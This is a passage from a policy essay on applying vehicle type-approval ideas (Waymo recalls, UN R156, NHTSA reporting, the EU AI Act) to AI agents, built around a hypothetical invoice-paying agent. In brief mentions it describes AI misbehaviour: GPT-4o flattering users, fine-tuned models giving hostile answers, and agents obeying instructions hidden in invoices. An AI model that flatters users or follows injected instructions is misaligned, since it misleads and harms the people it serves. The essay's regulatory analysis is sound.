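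There is also no settled rule for when a system needs an identifier. A working paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* proposes that an update to registered vehicles require an identifier for every approval the manufacturer assesses during the update, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for the system that approval covers.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, a company can change its driving software without asking the regulator. In August 2025, Waymo released software that predicted the intentions of other road users in a new way. Its cars already had a feature to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

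Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case of the fault to 22 September. On 30 October, the company decided to send out a fix without waiting for its next regular release. It had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, 18 days after the decision and eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

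Media reports had prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had developed a fix and whether it planned to file a recall for it. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, 23 days after finishing the repair. In US law, a recall is the formal process for correcting a safety defect, even if no car goes back to a workshop.

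It is less clear whether the repair worked. Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

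This does not prove that the incidents became more frequent, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix covers most of a school year. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA has kept the total count confidential. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

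At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, who was in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus, according to a preliminary account by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A software update alone would not have prevented this mistake, because the assistant was also part of the system.

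Under Regulation 156, Waymo would have had to record whether the August release affected anything approved. It very probably would have, because it introduced a new way of predicting what other road users would do. New tests would have caught the fault only if they included a stopped school bus. The authority might also have had to examine the fix before Waymo could deploy it, which could have prolonged the fault if the authority worked slowly.

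### Small updates to AI models

OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. An update released on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users and endorse doubtful ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company said the flattery probably came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

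The standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery, and the company went ahead with the release. As with Waymo's update, the trouble probably came from how changes interacted, which engineers can easily miss when they assess each change separately.

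Even a narrow change can have broad effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. A developer who tested only the code it wrote would have missed these answers.

An AI system's behavior can change even if its model does not. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. Its maker, xAI, blamed an update to code outside the model that had brought back old instructions, and said the update had been active for 16 hours. In August and September 2025, faults in the systems that Anthropic uses to run Claude lowered the quality of some answers. Some users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. In the worst hour, one of the faults sent 16% of the requests for one Claude model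 to the wrong servers.

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a system has changed. In the experiments described earlier, mentioning a benchmark changed the behaviour of Claude Fable 5.2 but hardly affected 5.1. If these results hold more generally, an authority that approved 5.1 could not assume that its test results, or even its test methods, were valid for 5.2.

### What counts as one type of agent

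An approved type has to be specific enough that test results for one copy apply to the others. For the invoice agent, a type could be one version of the model, one set of instructions, one list of tools and one gateway with stated maximum limits. All 5,000 firms that use the service within those limits would then use the same type.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the approval |
|---|---|---|
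| The developer changes the model's weights, the numbers that training sets | A new version replaces the model of 3 November | Repeat the competence tests, then extend the approval |
| The deployer changes instructions or tools | The agent gains a function for editing suppliers' bank details | New approval for a new power; tests and an extension for new wording |
| The user changes accounts or access | The firm adds a 141st supplier | None within the approved range, which the gateway enforces |
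| The agent builds up memory | It notes that one supplier always rounds its bills up | None for facts in a fixed format; tests for free text |

New weights should always reopen the approval, at least for testing. An engineer can usually tell which tests a change to a shuttle's braking software affects by reading the change, but nobody can tell this by comparing two sets of weights. If the gateway is the same, its tests remain valid and the examiner only has to repeat the tests of competence.

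Checking a new version need not take long. If the deployer has kept the old version's decisions on the 300,000 test invoices, it can run the new version on the same invoices, which would cost $30,000 by the earlier estimate, and have accountants read only the cases where the two disagree. If they disagree on one invoice in 1,000, the accountants have 300 to read. This comparison can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for, though it misses any mistake that both versions make.

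A developer can replace a model without changing its name, so the deployer may not know that it has changed. An approval would therefore have to require the developer to supply fixed versions, announce changes, and keep an approved version available long enough for the deployer to test its successor.

Changes to instructions are harder to track because they are easy to make. A product manager could add "pay promptly, since suppliers value it" in a minute, and the agent might then query fewer doubtful bills. The deployer should run the invoice tests after any such edit. Adding a tool is a bigger change because it alters what the agent can do. In the example, a function for editing bank details would remove the main protection against fraud, so the agent would need a new approval even if it passed every competence test.

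Most changes a user makes should not affect the approval, just as a passenger's choice of destination does not affect a shuttle's approval. The authority approves a range, such as one account holding up to €15,000, and the gateway refuses anything outside it. But restricting an agent can also cause harm. In the brick example, the agent paid a bill twice because an administrator had limited its access to the payment history. The approved range therefore needs a minimum for what the agent can read as well as a maximum for what it can do.

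Changes to an agent's memory have the weakest parallel in vehicle approval. After six months, each of the 5,000 firms has an agent with different notes, although nobody has released an update. One agent may have learned from an impatient clerk to stop querying a certain supplier. Another may have saved a dishonest supplier's claim that it always charges a late fee. The copies no longer make the same decisions, even though they still have the same version number.

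The deployer can limit how much memory changes an approved agent by letting it save only facts in a fixed format, such as a supplier's usual tax rate, and no general advice to itself. If the agent keeps free-text notes, an examiner could copy its memory from 50 firms, remove the names, and run the same test invoices with each copy. If the error rates differed widely, the authority would be dealing with many types of agent. It could then require the deployer to clear the memory regularly or repeat the test every few months.

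### An identifier for the invoice agent

A software identification number for the agent would have to cover the model, the instructions, the tools and the gateway. The deployer can compute a fingerprint of everything except the model, because it usually does not have the weights. The model's developer would have to sign a statement of which version it is supplying. The gateway could then record the combined identifier in the log, and an auditor could compare it with the approval.

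Even a correct identifier would not have revealed the faults at Anthropic, because they were in the systems that ran the model. The deployer could also run the same 200 test invoices every morning. This check would almost certainly catch a fault that spoiled one answer in 20, but it would have about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of missing a fault that spoiled one in 1,000.

For a general-purpose agent such as OpenAI's Dots, the identifier could still show which model and tools were running. But the agent's behavior depends largely on its memory and the user's accounts, which differ from user to user. An authority could approve the parts that all copies share, such as the spending limits, but it could not treat a test of one user's agent as a test of everyone's.

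### Substantial modification in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act already requires a new assessment when a high-risk AI system is substantially modified. Under Article 3(23), a change made after release is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's main requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A deployer or other company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system generally takes over the provider's duties.

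The invoice agent is not high-risk, but the definition is still a useful model. Like the questions in Regulation 156, it depends on whether the original evidence still holds. A new function for editing bank details would count under either. A new model version is harder to classify because nobody knows whether it affects compliance until they test it.

The definition also works poorly for an agent that changes in use. Nannini and colleagues say the line between expected adaptation and substantial modification is particularly hard to draw for agents. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They add that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on such changes. Their conclusion seems right, because a provider cannot show that it planned for a change it cannot trace.

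The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models apply a different test to companies that modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company that retrains a model slightly for its own use therefore avoids most of a model provider's duties.

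This is a reasonable way to divide legal duties, since otherwise thousands of small firms might count as model providers. But it would be a poor rule for deciding when to reopen an approval. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the 6,000 examples of insecure code took a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it, yet changed its behaviour far beyond programming.

### Change plans approved in advance

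In the US, a medical device manufacturer normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance by approving a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If a later change follows the plan, the manufacturer can release it without another review.

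The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts. The manufacturer first describes the changes it intends to make. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another. For example, the maker of a program that detects strokes on brain scans could plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. If the retrained version reaches the agreed accuracy on independent scans, the maker can release it to hospitals at once.

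The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider set out in advance, and that were part of the first assessment, do not count as substantial modifications.

Under Regulation 156, the authority certifies the manufacturer's process for judging its own changes. With a change plan, the authority also agrees in advance on the permitted changes and the pass marks, so the manufacturer has less room to persuade itself that an update is harmless.

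For the invoice agent, a plan could permit new versions of the same developer's model and new wording in the instructions. It would exclude new tools, higher spending limits and any change to the overnight queue. The deployer would test the new version on the 300,000 invoices, and the technical service would test it on its own secret set. If it passed both tests, 50 of the 5,000 firms would use it for a week before the rest. The deployer could go back to the previous version for 90 days.

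At 20 invoices a day, the 50 firms would process 5,000 invoices in that working week. If the update caused one mistake in 200 invoices, the firms would make about 25 wrong payments, and somebody would probably notice. If it raised the error rate from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, the expected number of mistakes would rise only from 0.5 to 1, a difference nobody could distinguish from chance. A gradual release can therefore limit the damage from a bad update but cannot replace the larger test.

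The plan should compare every version with the one the authority originally approved. If each version may instead make up to 10% more mistakes than the one before it, 12 updates could more than triple the error rate (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1). The authority could also limit the number of attempts or use new invoices each time. If a version that ought to fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer that submits 20 such versions has a 64% chance that at least one passes.

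A more basic weakness is that a plan covers only the problems its writers foresaw. OpenAI could have followed a detailed plan for GPT-4o and still released the flattering version, because nobody had set a pass mark for flattery. Comparing the agent's old and new versions on the same invoices helps, because accountants see every difference in the agent's behavior, including any that nobody predicted.

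Change plans suit both the invoice agent and the stroke detector because each does one kind of work, and its performance can be measured. The gateway also keeps a bad update from giving the invoice agent new powers. For Dots, a plan could cover changes to spending limits or tools, but whoever writes it would have to decide in advance which tests show that a new model is still good enough at almost anything a user might ask. A broad sample of tasks would catch a general decline but could easily miss a new fault in one kind of task.

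### Security fixes and frequent releases

Suppose the authority takes six weeks to examine each new model and the developer releases one every two months. Without a change plan, the firms would use an outdated model for most of the year. This matters little for ordinary improvements, because a model that met the standard in March still meets it in May. The delay is more serious if fraudsters have discovered a weakness in the old model.

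Regulation 156 partly avoids this conflict. If a security patch does not affect anything approved, the manufacturer can install it after testing it and recording why no extension is necessary. Many fixes to the agent's gateway would qualify. For example, if a fraudster could bypass the supplier register by putting a space in an account number, the deployer could correct the gateway and rerun the examiner's script within an hour.

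A weakness in the model itself is harder to fix quickly. If a hidden phrase makes the agent accept false late fees, the developer may have to retrain the model, which could change its behaviour in other situations. Until someone has tested the new version, it could be more dangerous than the old one.

Waymo's later recalls suggest an interim measure, which is to restrict where a system operates while a fix is being developed. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, the company changed its maps and weather controls to keep its cars off higher-speed roads when and where flooding was more likely. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May for 3,791 vehicles, states that the final remedy was still being developed. In June the company recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter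 closed construction zones on freeways, and it restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

In both cases Waymo narrowed the operating domain at once and left the difficult repair for later. The deployer of the invoice agent could do the same by sending every invoice that mentions a late fee to a clerk. An authority could let deployers impose such restrictions immediately and report them afterwards, but require approval to lift them. The extra work for clerks would give the deployer a reason to finish the repair.

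Returning to an earlier approved version should also need no new permission. OpenAI could start withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o quickly because the previous version was still available. For an agent, the deployer must also check that the older version can read any memory saved since the update. The gateway should hold any queued payments, as it should after other faults.

Some emergencies will require new software because restricting the system or returning to an earlier version will not be enough. The authority could allow the deployer to release the new software immediately and submit the full test results within ten working days. If the results were inadequate, the deployer would have to return to the approved version and restrict it. Without such a deadline, companies would have an incentive to describe every new release as a security fix.

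## Duties of the approval holder

The approval authority accepts the risk that remains when a vehicle enters service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for the vehicle's safety. Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, that responsibility lasts as long as the driving system is available on the vehicle.

Suppose a shuttle company gets approval in 2027, and four years later a new kind of electric scooter that the shuttle's sensors detect poorly becomes popular. The authority may have been right to approve the shuttle, but the shuttle has since become more dangerous. The company has to notice and correct this, and its approval does not excuse a failure to do so.

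An approval holder can carry out its duties only while it exists. If it goes bankrupt, the authority can withdraw the approval but cannot write a software update. The problem would probably be more common with AI agents, because many of the companies that build them are young. Banks could let an agent's payment credentials expire every month unless the approval holder confirms that it still supports the agent. An abandoned agent would then stop instead of running for years without repairs.

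### The safety management system

The Commission's rules let an authority audit how the manufacturer meets this lifelong duty. The manufacturer's safety management system must include a way to find safety gaps in vehicles already on the road and to update those vehicles if necessary. The departments responsible for safety and cybersecurity need effective ways to communicate. Independent internal auditors must check regularly, for example every two years, that staff follow the processes. The manufacturer also signs a declaration that it will maintain the system, and must tell the authority about any change that affects its three-year certificate.

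These requirements matter because someone in a company often notices a problem before the company acts on it. OpenAI, for instance, released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite some expert testers' doubts. A safety management system should at least specify who must respond to such a warning before a release.

An examiner could test this part of a deployer's organisation with a drill. The examiner would pose as a customer, tell the accounting-software company's help desk that the invoice agent has made a wrong payment, and measure how long the report takes to reach somebody who can change the agent. Two examiners would easily agree on whether it took hours or weeks.

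The rules require a carmaker to hold its suppliers to comparable standards, and it usually can, because a firm that makes cameras needs the carmaker's orders. The accounting-software company has much less leverage, since it may be one of thousands of customers of a far larger model developer. Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist contract terms that make them responsible for an agent's unexpected actions, because the risk is so unpredictable.

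British finance offers a partial solution. The Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource work to ensure that the supplier discloses developments that could materially affect the service. The supplier must also cooperate with the regulator and give it access to relevant data and premises. IT suppliers have responded by offering special terms to financial firms. An authority for AI agents could likewise set the minimum terms itself. A developer that refused them would lose every approved service as a customer, so they would be harder to refuse than the same terms requested by one small company.

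### What manufacturers must report

In the EU, a manufacturer must notify the authorities and the Commission "without delay" of a critical occurrence. This is a collision with the driving system engaged that causes an injury needing medical assistance, sets off an airbag or does damage above "a certain threshold", which the regulation does not specify. The manufacturer has a month to report some other problems that it must remedy. It must also report yearly on all reportable occurrences, giving totals per hour of operation or per kilometre.

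An authority could write a similar list for the invoice agent:

| Occurrence with a vehicle | First EU deadline | Possible equivalent for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with an injury, an airbag deployment or serious damage | Without delay | One firm loses more than €5,000, or ten firms suffer the same mistake |
| Driving outside the operational design domain | One month | The gateway lets through a payment that it should have refused |
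| Failure to reach a safe stopped state when necessary | One month | The agent goes on queuing payments after a stop command |
| A modification to correct a newly discovered, significant safety problem | One month | The deployer rewrites the instructions because the model misreads credit notes |
| Cybersecurity problems, lost connections, misuse, tampering or repairs | Yearly report | Suppliers hide instructions in invoices, or clerks approve payments without reading them |

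The yearly report must also show that the system performs on the road as the manufacturer said it would before approval. This is perhaps the most useful of these duties for agents, because it tests the safety case against experience. If 5,000 firms each use an agent to process 20 invoices a day on 250 working days, it handles 25 million invoices a year. A criterion of at most one wrong payment in 100,000 would allow about 250. If the firms report 900, the safety case was wrong. It may be wrong even if they report 240, because they might discover only half of their wrong payments.

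The American crash-reporting order covers fewer events but defines them more precisely. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since 16 June 2025, gives companies five calendar days to report a crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, a crash after which a vehicle needs towing also counts. Companies must report these crashes only if the system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

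Companies must report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The 2025 version ended the one-day deadline for some crashes, the monthly reports from companies with no crashes, and most duplicate reports. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, keeps the order in this form and mentions plans to turn it into a regulation. The agency expects 9,574 reports and updates a year and estimates that they will take companies 19,208 hours, down from 31,319 under the earlier rules.

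NHTSA treats the reports as an early warning and does not collect total mileage with them, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone. Companies also don't have to report near misses. Waymo knew of no collisions from its school-bus fault, so it had nothing to report under the order, and media reports alerted the agency. The EU's one-month duty to report modifications would probably have covered Waymo's fix, if passing a stopped school bus counts as a significant safety problem.

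The American order is stricter about when a company counts as knowing of a crash. A media report, a lawsuit or a customer's allegation starts the five-day deadline, even if the company has not verified it. The EU's list refers to critical occurrences "known to the manufacturer". NHTSA also publishes its data every month, whereas the EU regulation requires authorities only to share the reports with one another and the Commission. But companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the description of the crash and whether the car was within its operational design domain, so the public may not learn whether the car crashed in conditions it was designed for.

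The data have other flaws. According to NHTSA, companies have sometimes reported a driver-assistance system as an automated driving system, or the reverse. Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Reed and colleagues point out that a company that monitors rigorously produces evidence against itself, while one that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance.

An authority for agents should therefore adopt the American definition of notice, so that the time limit starts when a customer complains. For the invoice agent, it could also compare the deployer's reports with the banks' records of customers asking for mistaken payments back. A deployer that reported 20 wrong payments in a year when the banks received 600 such requests would have to explain the difference.

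For a general-purpose agent such as OpenAI's Dots, an authority would have to define events by their effects. These could include spending money without the required approval, deleting something the user cannot recover, or continuing after a stop command. Sending private information to the wrong person should count too, but the user may be the only one who knows who should have received it, so the authority would never learn of many such mistakes.

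### Suspension, withdrawal and recall

Withdrawing an approval ends a manufacturer's permission to sell new vehicles of that type, but an authority needs the power to order a recall to get vehicles already on the road repaired. Under the EU's general law on vehicle approval, a manufacturer must fix dangerous vehicles, or recall them if necessary. If the manufacturer does not take adequate action, national authorities can restrict sales and registrations or order a recall.

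NHTSA has no approval to withdraw, so it relies mainly on recalls. Manufacturers start most of these, but the agency can order one if it finds a defect and the company refuses to act. California could suspend Cruise because the state requires a permit for driverless cars.

An AI agent that runs as a hosted service is easier to recall than a car with a faulty part. Many car owners ignore recall letters, whereas a company whose accounting agent serves 5,000 firms can replace the model for all of them in one night. An examiner can test the recall process before approval by ordering the company to return several hundred test copies to an earlier version and counting how many still run the newer one the next morning.

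Suspension is easy to enforce through the banks, but an authority might hesitate too long because 5,000 firms would suddenly have to pay their bills by hand. The law could let it suspend an agent for ten days on reasonable suspicion and require stronger evidence for any extension. The authority could also suspend one function, such as payments without a clerk's approval, while the rest of the service continued.

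### Who takes on the driver's duties

When a car without a driver runs a red light, someone must still be responsible. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the driver's duties among three roles. The authorised self-driving entity is the company responsible for how the vehicle drives. It must be of good repute and financially sound, and the government can fine it or order it to correct a fault or compensate people. The user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to take control. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees the trip, for example by responding to a breakdown.

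*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a brief from the European think tank Interface, explains that the user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives itself. The user must still respond to a request to take over, and keeps non-driving duties such as making sure children wear seat belts. Under a separate law from 2018, the insurer first compensates the victim of a crash and can then claim the money from whoever was responsible.

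Much of the 2024 Act is not yet in operation. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation, including authorisation. The government's consultation on ten draft safety principles closed on 9 September 2026. The part of the Act that governs permits for automated passenger services has been in force since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026). The government is still working out operator licensing, sanctions and incident investigation, and TransportXtra's *Self-driving technology framework consultation launched* reported plans for another consultation in the second half of 2026.

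Restrictions on how companies market driver assistance take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). They are meant to stop companies from presenting assistance as self-driving. The FIA warns that drivers who confuse the two may trust the system too much, or distrust it and switch it off. Agents need a similar rule, because a company could advertise its agent as autonomous while its contract makes the user responsible for checking every action.

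Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. The vehicle's owner must maintain it and make sure a technical supervisor is available. The supervisor is a person, not a company, and does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. If the vehicle cannot continue by itself, it proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor must also switch the system off when necessary and contact any passengers after an emergency stop.

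British law gives the main responsibility to the company that knows the software. German law leaves more responsibility with the owner, who may know little about the software, but gives the supervisor tasks that a person can realistically do remotely.

An approval for the invoice agent could combine the two. The accounting-software company would be the authorised entity. The clerk would not be responsible for payments that the agent makes by itself within its limits, but would have to respond to requests that give enough information and time. Like the German vehicle, the gateway would propose a specific action, such as holding one payment, instead of just warning of a problem.

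### One wrong payment

Suppose a tile supplier credits the building firm €180 for broken tiles. The scanned credit note has a minus sign in front of the amount but no heading. The agent reads it as an invoice and pays €180. Nobody approves the payment, because the firm requires approval only for payments of €200 or more. The firm is now €360 worse off than it should be.

An investigation finds that the model's developer knew from its own tests that the model sometimes misses minus signs in scans, but had not told its customers. The accounting-software company had tested the agent only on credit notes with a clear heading. The firm's clerk had until the next morning to cancel the payment, but never opened the list of queued payments.

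Interface proposes that liability should follow control, as in the UK's vehicle laws. It ranks agents on five levels of autonomy. Liability stays largely with the user at the lowest two levels and shifts towards developers and providers as the level rises. Interface hopes this would encourage developers to build better controls, such as approval steps for risky actions.

The principle suggests that the firm should not bear this loss, because nobody there decided to make the payment. But the levels also depend on how general the agent's task is and which tools it can reach. By those measures the invoice agent ranks low, which would leave liability with the firm. The brief also groups the supply-side companies as "the developer", so it does not help much in choosing between the model's developer and the accounting-software company. The British law that the brief draws on is clearer, because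 one named company accepts responsibility before the vehicle may drive itself.

Reed and colleagues start by arguing that a party should be accountable only if it has both knowledge and control. In this case nobody had both. The developer knew about the minus signs but did not control how customers used the model. The accounting-software company controlled the agent but did not know about the fault, and the clerk could stop the payment but had no reason to suspect it. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible, but also hold suppliers to account according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. That seems fair, but applying those criteria to a €180 payment takes a long investigation.

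No party should expect to escape responsibility by blaming the agent. Reed and colleagues describe how an automated scoring system at the Dutch tax authority marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected this.

EU law currently gives the building firm little help. Nannini and colleagues explain that a company that builds an agent on someone else's general-purpose model must obtain the developer's technical documentation. If the agent is high-risk, the company must also include the model's known limitations in its risk management. But the invoice agent is not high-risk. The documentation is also generic, as Reed and colleagues note, so it might not mention minus signs in scanned credit notes. Under the EU's revised Product Liability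 Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, individuals, but not companies, can claim compensation. The firm would have to rely mainly on its contract.

The firm could also take on new duties by using the agent for a new purpose. If it let the agent decide which private customers may pay in instalments, the agent would be judging creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk also becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. Nannini and colleagues therefore suggest that companies offering general-purpose agent platforms either exclude such uses by contract and by technical means or design for the strictest rules that foreseeable uses would trigger.

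An approval could settle the €360 more simply. As the approval holder, the accounting-software company would compensate the firm at once and correct the agent for all its customers. It could then claim the money from the developer, which had failed to disclose a known fault. British insurers similarly pay crash victims before seeking the money elsewhere. The clerk's inaction would matter only if the approved instructions required the clerk to check the list.

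The holder is also best placed to see the scale of the problem. If each of the 5,000 firms receives one such credit note a month and the agent misreads them all, the firms are together €1.8 million worse off every month, but no single firm has much reason to investigate.

That sum could also bankrupt a small holder, so an authority would probably have to require insurance. Insurers can cover car crashes fairly easily because most happen independently. They may charge much more to cover an agent whose copies could all make the same mistake in the same week.

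OpenAI both develops and deploys Dots, so there is no dispute between developer and deployer over responsibility, but there can still be one between the company and the user. Interface asks whether a user should have given clearer instructions or the developer should have made the agent better at interpreting unclear ones. One workable rule would make the user responsible for the goal, as a passenger is for the destination, and the company responsible for steps the user neither requested nor approved. But if a user asks for "a cheap flight" and gets a non-refundable one with two night-time changes, people could reasonably disagree about whether the user or the company chose it.

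### Existing duties to report AI incidents

Under current AI law, nobody would have to report the €180 payment to a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers. The Act presumes a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models. Under the developers' voluntary code of practice, the first report is due within two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within 15 days if it seriously harms health or property.

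Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets similar deadlines for providers of high-risk systems, who generally have at most 15 days to report a serious incident, or ten days if someone has died. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. In California, developers of the most advanced models have had to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

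These duties concern severe harm and include nothing like the EU's yearly report on how an approved vehicle performs in ordinary use. Data protection law covers some smaller mistakes. If the agent emailed a self-employed plasterer's bank details to a stranger, the building firm would normally have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the mistake was unlikely to put the plasterer at risk.

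Any broader duty would have to specify which company must report. The American crash order requires only one report per crash unless another company has materially different information, and it encourages companies to cite each other's report numbers. For an agent, the developer and the deployer will nearly always have different information, so both should report, under a shared number that lets the authority connect a known weakness in the model with a wrong payment at a building firm.

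### Models that anyone can download

Some developers, including Mistral and DeepSeek, publish model weights so that anyone can download and run them. Once thousands of people have copies, the developer cannot correct or recall them, and may not know who has them. If the fault with minus signs were in such a model, the developer could publish a warning and a fixed version, but it couldn't make anyone install it.

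For the invoice agent, approving the deployed service solves most of this problem. The accounting-software company runs its own copy of the model, so an authority can order it to switch all 5,000 firms to another one. Downloadable weights also make supervision easier in some ways. The deployer can compute a fingerprint of the model, nobody else can replace the model without the deployer's knowledge, and an investigator can rerun an old payment years later on exactly the same version.

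The deployer may, however, get less information about the model's faults. The AI Act exempts developers of freely licensed open models from documenting those models for companies that build on them, unless the model poses systemic risk. A deployer that chose such a model would have to do more testing itself and might have nobody to claim money from. The authority could accept this arrangement if the deployer had enough insurance and skilled staff.

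One popular model might also be part of many approved services. Carmakers faced a similar problem when they had to recall tens of millions of vehicles because of faulty airbag inflators from one supplier, Takata. An authority would need a register showing which services use which model, so that it could warn every affected service about a fault. Even slight retraining changes a model's fingerprint, so the register should also record the original model each version was made from.

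The building firm might instead download a model and build its own invoice agent, making the firm both deployer and user. Full approval for one agent could cost more than the firm would save on bookkeeping. The firm's bank could offer a simple alternative, such as a credential with a low daily limit, a fixed list of payees and an overnight queue, and require an approved service for anything beyond those limits.

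Service approval does not help with people who never apply for it. A fraudster can download a model, retrain it to remove its safeguards and use it to write fake invoices. Police can stop an unregistered car because it has to use public roads. Banks and email providers can sometimes block payments and messages in a similar way, but someone can use a model on a private computer to search for weaknesses in other people's software without going through any company that could stop them. If a model is dangerous enough when used by such people, a regulator has to act before the developer publishes the weights, because no later order can remove every copy.

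## Existing and proposed approval rules for AI

Few AI laws require a company to get permission before it releases a product. The European Union's AI Act contains a procedure much like type approval, but only a small group of systems must go through it. The United States relies on voluntary commitments, though the head of Anthropic has been asking Congress for binding rules.

### High-risk systems in the EU

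The AI Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as medical devices and lifts. The assessor must also examine the AI. The second is AI for sensitive uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring, border control and facial recognition.

For almost every use on the list, the provider assesses its own system. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. This procedure is closer to American self-certification than to type approval. Nannini and colleagues describe a typical recruitment agent, which screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejection emails. The agent is high-risk, but its provider may sell it before any outsider has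 examined it.

A provider may decide that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but the provider must record its reasons and register the system. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, so it would not apply to the recruitment agent.

Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or emotions, may need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated. The provider can avoid this only by fully applying harmonised standards, which the EU accepts as evidence of compliance. Most of those standards were still drafts in early 2026. The notified body audits the provider's quality management, reads the technical file and can run its own tests. If necessary, it can also access the training data and the model. Its certificate lasts at most four years, and the provider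 needs the body's approval for changes that could affect compliance.

Nearly all of this also appears in vehicle type approval, so EU law already has a form of type approval for AI. Legislators chose to apply it to facial recognition but not to agents that rank job applicants or pay invoices.

The rules for the listed uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying both until the standards were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

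The AI Act leaves automated vehicles, along with aircraft, ships and trains, to their existing approval laws rather than applying its high-risk rules to them directly. Legislators did not want to interfere with the authorities already examining these products. When the Commission writes new rules under the vehicle approval law, however, it must take into account the AI Act's requirements on subjects such as risk management, data quality and human oversight.

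The same division of labour could work for agents. A general law would list the subjects that every authority must cover, and an authority that knows the field would turn them into tests. The drawback is that the law would change nothing until that authority rewrote its own rules.

### General-purpose models in the EU and China

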